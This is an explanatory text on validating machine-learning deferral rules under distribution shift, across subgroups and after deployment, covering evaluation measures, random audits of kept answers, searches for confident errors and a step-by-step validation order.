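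## Validating a deferral rule under shift, across groups and after deployment

A certified threshold limits the error rate only while new cases resemble the calibration set. A new product line, a new camera or a different mix of customers can make cases differ from that set with little change in the model's confidence.

### What shift does to the gain from deferral

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested deferral on satellite and aerial images. They used clean images to train a simple classifier on the features from each of 16 image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers). They then added cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. Mean accuracy across four data sets fell from 84% on clean images to 34% with cloud at level 3 and 15% at level 5, and almost every model became overconfident.

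The gain from deferral here is the accuracy on the most confident 90% of answers minus the accuracy on all answers. This gain shrank towards zero as the corruption got worse. For four encoders it ended slightly below zero, which means the deferred answers were right more often than the kept ones.

Part of this decline comes from lower accuracy, not from the confidence score. If accuracy is a, deferring 10% of the cases can raise accuracy on the rest to at most a/0.9, and only if every deferred answer is wrong. The largest possible gain is therefore 9.3 percentage points at 84% accuracy but only 1.7 points at 15%, so even a perfect confidence score would have helped little under the heaviest cloud. Low accuracy can't explain the negative gains, but they are so close to zero that they may partly be noise.

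E-AURC, the excess area under the risk-coverage curve, also depends on accuracy, so the table includes the normalised scale used earlier (0 is ideal, 1 is random). This scale divides E-AURC by its value for a random score, −a ln a, where a is accuracy. The last two columns are rough because they are calculated from averages over the encoders.

| Test images | Mean accuracy | E-AURC | E-AURC of a random score | Normalised |
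|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.038 | 0.146 | 0.26 |
| Motion blur, level 5 | 47% | 0.148 | 0.355 | 0.42 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 0.187 | 0.367 | 0.51 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 0.201 | 0.285 | 0.71 |

The ranking therefore got worse, partly because of confident errors. Lehmann and colleagues counted wrong answers with confidence above 0.9 on images whose features the corruption had moved by more than the median. These made up 9.9% of test samples on average, but 14% for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 6% for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. The count leaves out the half of the images whose features moved least, so the full share of confident errors may be higher. It also comes from a single training run.

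Recalibration on clean images did not help. For the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, ECE under level-3 cloud was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after.

Cattelan and Silva's results on ranking under shift are less alarming. They tuned confidence scores on clean ImageNet images and tested them on corrupted images and on ImageNetV2, a new set that other researchers had collected using the original procedure. Less accurate models rank their answers worse even on ordinary images, and the results under shift followed the same relationship. Ranking got worse for every model on ImageNetV2, but by about as much as the drop in accuracy would predict. Shift may therefore harm ranking little beyond the decline that normally accompanies lower accuracy.

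This is little help to an operator who doesn't know that accuracy has fallen. In the same study, a ResNet-50 network was 80.8% accurate on clean images and 58.9% accurate at the second level of corruption. Getting back to 80.8% would require deferring 27% of the images even with a perfect confidence score, 41% with the tuned score, and 48% with the maximum class probability. But finding those thresholds required labels for the corrupted images. A threshold chosen on clean images to reach 80.8% accuracy would defer nothing, because the network already met that target on clean images, and 41% of the answers to corrupted images would be wrong.

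### Signals of shift from outside the confidence score

Confidence may not fall when the inputs change, so Lehmann and colleagues suggest measuring how far a new case's features lie from those typical of its predicted class, or from those of the nearest training examples. They cite TARDIS, which detects shifted satellite images from a network's internal activations, and SHRUG-FM, which combines signs of unusual inputs with the model's uncertainty to decide when to abstain from mapping floods, landslides and burn scars.

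In their measurements, the encoders with the most confident errors tended to be those whose features moved least under corruption, so a distance measure might be weakest for the models where it is most needed. They did not test whether such a measure improves deferral.

Adding such a signal can also make deferral worse on ordinary cases. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and used logistic regression to combine two confidence measures with the distance between an image's features and the average for its predicted class. Adding distance to the two confidence measures lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.924 to 0.881. With 250 calibration images, the three-signal score could not certify a 5% error rate at any threshold, although confidence alone could. The experiment used one training run and no shifted images, so it shows a possible harm from the extra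 signal but doesn't test whether the signal helps under shift.

Using the distance measure as a separate alarm avoids this drawback. The confidence score still ranks ordinary cases as before, and the operator labels some of the distant cases when unusually many arrive.

However, a detector of unusual inputs cannot replace the deferral rule. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, point out that even a perfect detector would keep the model's errors on familiar cases and reject unfamiliar cases that the model gets right. If the shop's model has never seen photos from a new warehouse, some of its answers there will still be right, and deferring those cases wastes the staff's time. If the shop introduces "repair" as a fourth remedy without adding it to the model's options, the model will be wrong on every case that calls for a repair, even when the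 photos look familiar.

Liang and colleagues judge a confidence score by the errors that remain among the answers that are not deferred, whatever caused those errors. They propose scores based on margins between the raw logits and report that these were more reliable than softmax scores under moderate shift.

The choice of test cases matters as much as the choice of score. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) collected ten data sets in *WILDS* with shifts that occur in practice, such as a new hospital in tumour detection or a new camera in wildlife monitoring. They warn that a model can be robust to artificial corruption and still fail on these shifts. An operator can do the same kind of test by excluding one hospital, warehouse or time period from both training and calibration, then testing on it.

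### A group that gets worse as the average improves

Shift can also come from a change in the mix of familiar cases. Suppose the shop's kept answers are wrong 2% of the time on clothing and 20% of the time on electronics. If electronics make up 5% of the kept answers, the overall error rate is 2.9%. If their share grows to 20%, the overall rate rises to 5.6%, even though the model is as accurate as before on each type of product. Koh and colleagues call this subpopulation shift. In one of their examples, a model that identifies land use from satellite images is 55.3% accurate in the Americas and 32.8% accurate in Africa.

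Deferral can widen differences between groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied models that rely on a misleading clue. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may still need treatment.

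To analyse such cases, Jones and colleagues define the margin of an answer as its confidence if it is right, and minus its confidence if it is wrong. With a threshold τ, the system keeps right answers with a margin of at least τ and wrong answers with a margin of at most −τ. The accuracy of the kept answers is therefore

A(τ) = P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)]

If the margins have a symmetric, left-log-concave distribution, accuracy on the cases the model does not defer provably moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. Left-log-concave means that the logarithm of the cumulative distribution function is concave for all values up to the mean, as it is for the normal distribution. Raising the threshold never lowers this accuracy if accuracy without deferral is at least 50%, and never increases it if accuracy without deferral is below 50%.

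The reason is easiest to see with a bell curve. If the curve is centred above zero, confident errors lie further out in the tail than equally confident right answers, so they become rare faster as the threshold rises. The reverse happens if it is centred below zero.

A group can follow one pattern while the whole population follows the other. Suppose 90% of cases have margins centred at 1 and the other 10% have margins centred at −0.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. Jones and colleagues measure confidence in two-class problems as half the log odds, so a threshold of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.88.

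| | Larger group | Smaller group | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without deferral | 84% | 31% | 79% |
| Coverage at a threshold of 1 | 52% | 38% | 51% |
| Accuracy of kept answers | 96% | 18% | 90% |

Average accuracy on automatic answers rises by 11 percentage points, but in the smaller group it falls by 13. Deferral still reduces the number of wrong automatic answers in that group from 69 to 31 per 100 cases, because it sends 62 of the 100 to a person. Whether the group gains overall depends on how well that person does.

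Jones and colleagues tested five data sets of images and text. They grouped cases by correct label and misleading clue, and called the group with the lowest accuracy without deferral the worst group. Deferral raised average accuracy on all five data sets. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour and the clue is gender, it lowered accuracy in the worst group. On three others, including the X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, deferring half of all cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

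A group with accuracy above 50% can still become less accurate as the system defers more. In the worst groups in the X-ray data and in a set of bird photographs, accuracy first rose and then fell with more deferral. Both groups were above 50%, but their margins were skewed towards confident errors, so the theorem did not apply.

The study also compared each system with a hypothetical one that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chooses which ones to keep without regard to group. The real systems did substantially worse on the worst group. In the invented example, the hypothetical system would be 52% accurate on the smaller group instead of 18%.

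As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained models to minimise the loss of whichever group had the highest loss, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation. Accuracy in the worst-performing group then improved consistently as the system deferred more. The method requires a group label for each training case, so it can't protect a group that nobody has identified.

### What each evaluation measure can hide

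A measure that averages over thresholds or groups can conceal these problems, and the common measures conceal different things.

AUROC does not measure accuracy, so a model that is right 60% of the time can have the same AUROC as one that is right 99% of the time. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) includes accuracy, but it depends heavily on the few most confident answers. Suppose a model makes one error in 1,000 answers. AURC is 0.0023 if the error has the 100th highest confidence score and 0.0075 if it has the highest, because the error then counts at every coverage, even when the system would keep only a handful of answers.

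*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* proposes the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) to correct this. It averages the share of all cases that are both kept and wrong. In the example, moving the error from 100th place to first raises AUGRC only from 0.0009 to 0.0010. For a model with accuracy a,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

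AUGRC lies between 0 and ½, and lower is better. For the earlier model with 100 errors in 1,000 answers and an AUROC of 0.66, it is 0.036, compared with 0.050 for a random score. When two scores are compared on the same model's answers, accuracy is fixed, so the formula implies that AUGRC ranks them in the same order as AUROC. AUGRC therefore gives no information about the shape of the risk-coverage curve beyond what AUROC already provides.

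All three measures depend only on the order of the answers, so uniform inflation doesn't affect them. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose a measure for users who take stated confidence at face value. Their Behavioral Alignment Score starts from a user who answers only if the confidence s is at least t, and awards points as in Kalai and colleagues' proposal for tests, with a loss of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Averaging over all values of t from 0 to 1 gives the contribution of each answer:

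- s if the answer is right
- s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong

A wrong answer contributes −1.4 at a confidence of 0.90, −3.6 at 0.99 and −5.9 at 0.999. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected contribution is highest when the confidence s equals p.

The Behavioral Alignment Score can distinguish models that score about the same on other measures. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had nearly the same accuracy (19.4% and 20.2%), ECE (0.681 and 0.688) and AURC (0.75 and 0.74). Llama's Behavioral Alignment Score was lower (−2.97, compared with −1.26 for Mistral) because more of its wrong answers had a confidence close to 1.

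That difference matters less to an operator who chooses the threshold from labelled data. When Wu and colleagues recalibrated Llama's confidence with isotonic regression, its score rose from −2.97 to 0.02, the same score as a model that is right 19.4% of the time and always states 19.4% confidence. Recalibration removed the penalty for overconfidence, but the corrected confidence was hardly more useful for choosing answers than a constant. The score is also sensitive to tiny differences near certainty. A wrong answer given exactly 100% confidence would make it minus infinity, so the result depends on the value that replaces 100%.

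A deferral system runs at one threshold, and none of these averages gives the error rate there. Cattelan and Silva note that when two risk-coverage curves cross, the better system depends on the operating point, and AURC does not show this. They also report the highest coverage at which a system reaches a stated accuracy. For a system about to be deployed, the essential figures are the threshold, the coverage, the number of kept answers tested and how many of those were wrong. The risk-coverage curve is still worth publishing too, because another user may need a different threshold.

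### Errors that nobody labels

After deployment, staff usually check only the deferred cases. A learned deferral rule therefore gets too little training data, and the operator doesn't see errors in the cases that weren't deferred. In the 1,000-answer example with the 200 least confident answers deferred, staff find 60 errors among those 200 and miss the 40 among the other 800. If a new range of televisions raises the number of missed errors from 40 to 80, the staff's records won't show the increase.

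The records can even look better while the system gets worse. If an update makes the model more confident on every case and the threshold stays the same, the system defers fewer cases, so staff find fewer errors.

Complaints fill this gap unevenly. A customer who is wrongly denied a refund will probably complain, but one who gets a refund when the policy called for a replacement may see no reason to.

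In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) call confident errors "unknown unknowns", a term from Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2015). They argue that only an outside source of correct labels can reveal such errors. An operator can use such a source to estimate how common the errors are or to find as many as possible.

### A random audit of kept cases

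To estimate the error rate among kept cases, the operator draws a random sample of them and has someone establish the right answer to each. The bound used to certify thresholds applies here too. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is 0.99^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. So if 299 randomly drawn kept cases contain no errors, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%.

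Such a strict audit often fails good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 299 cases. A larger audit can allow a few errors and still support the same claim.

| Errors allowed | Kept cases to check | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
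| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

The operator has to choose the row before starting the audit. If they find an error in the first 299 cases, extend the sample to 473 and keep going until a row fits, they have more than a 5% chance of approving a system whose error rate is above 1%. An operator who audits every month and wants 95% confidence in all twelve results together needs 546 cases without an error each month.

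The result applies only to the mix of cases in the period the sample came from. It is also weak evidence about small groups. If electronics make up 3% of kept cases, a sample of 299 will contain about nine of them, and nine right answers out of nine are compatible with an error rate as high as 28%. To show that the error rate on electronics is at most 1%, the operator needs a separate sample of 299 kept electronics cases with no errors.

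Unequal sampling is acceptable if the operator corrects for it. Suppose an audit checks 300 of 800 kept electronics cases and 300 of 20,000 other kept cases, and finds 30 errors in electronics and 3 in the rest. The estimated error totals are 80 and 200, so the estimated overall error rate is 280/20,800, or 1.3%. Without the correction, the estimate would be 33/600, or 5.5%.

### Searching for confident errors

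Random audits are inefficient for finding rare errors. If 0.2% of kept answers are wrong, checking 500 yields one error on average. Lakkaraju and colleagues designed a search that relies on systematic errors tending to occur in similar cases, and uses each result to decide where to look next. In their example, a model trained on pictures of black dogs and of white or brown cats confidently labels white dogs as cats.

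The search treats the model as a black box and works as follows:

1. Take the cases to which the model gave a chosen answer with high confidence.
2. Divide them into groups with similar features and similar confidence, each with a short description such as "electronics, price above 200".
3. Check one case from each group.
4. From then on, check a random case from the group with the highest sum of two numbers, the average payoff so far and a bonus for groups with few checks. The payoff is 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer, less the cost of the check.
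5. Give recent results more weight, because removing errors from a group makes the remaining ones harder to find. Stop when the budget runs out.

The bonus prevents the search from settling too early on the first group where it finds an error. The descriptions are also useful because they show the operator what the errors have in common. But the method works only if the recorded features distinguish errors from other cases. If wrong refunds look like right ones in every recorded feature, the search does no better than checking cases at random.

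The number of errors found can't be used to estimate the error rate, because the search deliberately checks more cases where errors are common. In the 1,000-answer example, 800 answers are kept, and the only errors among them are 40 of the 50 electronics answers, so the true error rate is 5%. A search that checks 45 electronics cases and 15 others might find 36 errors, or 60% of the cases checked. Finding no errors is also hard to interpret, because the search may have checked the wrong groups. Weighting can't fully correct the count, because the search chooses each group based on earlier results and some cases may have had no chance of being selected.

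The search results can still help improve the system. The operator can add the product type to a learned deferral rule, or send all electronics to staff until the model improves. The operator then needs a new random sample to measure the effect of the change, because the old errors were used to design the change.

### An order for validation

The order of the tests matters because changing the system after seeing a result makes that result unreliable. The following sequence leaves fresh data for each decision.

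1. Before running any tests, write down the target error rate, the groups that need their own figures and the changes most likely to occur in use.
2. Divide the labelled cases into one part for fitting scores and rules, one for choosing the threshold and one for the final test. Keep cases from the same customer or patient together. Set aside one complete source, such as a warehouse or hospital, that appears in none of these parts.
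3. Choose the threshold on the second part with a method that certifies its error rate. If none passes, go back to the score or the model before using the test data.
4. On the third part, report coverage, kept answers and kept errors at that threshold, for all cases and for each group. Check some stricter thresholds as well, since a group whose accuracy falls as the threshold rises probably has confident errors.
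5. Apply the same threshold, unchanged, to the source set aside in step 2. If the error rate is too high there, defer all cases from new sources until there are enough labelled ones to choose a threshold for them.
6. Run the system for a trial period in which staff still decide every case without seeing its answers. This gives labels for the cases it would have kept, from the conditions in which it will work.
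7. After launch, audit kept cases at random on a fixed schedule, and give the search for confident errors a separate budget. Let alarms from a shift detector, or a sudden change in the deferral rate, trigger an extra audit.
8. After any change to the model, the prompt, the list of options or the score, return to step 3 with newly labelled cases.
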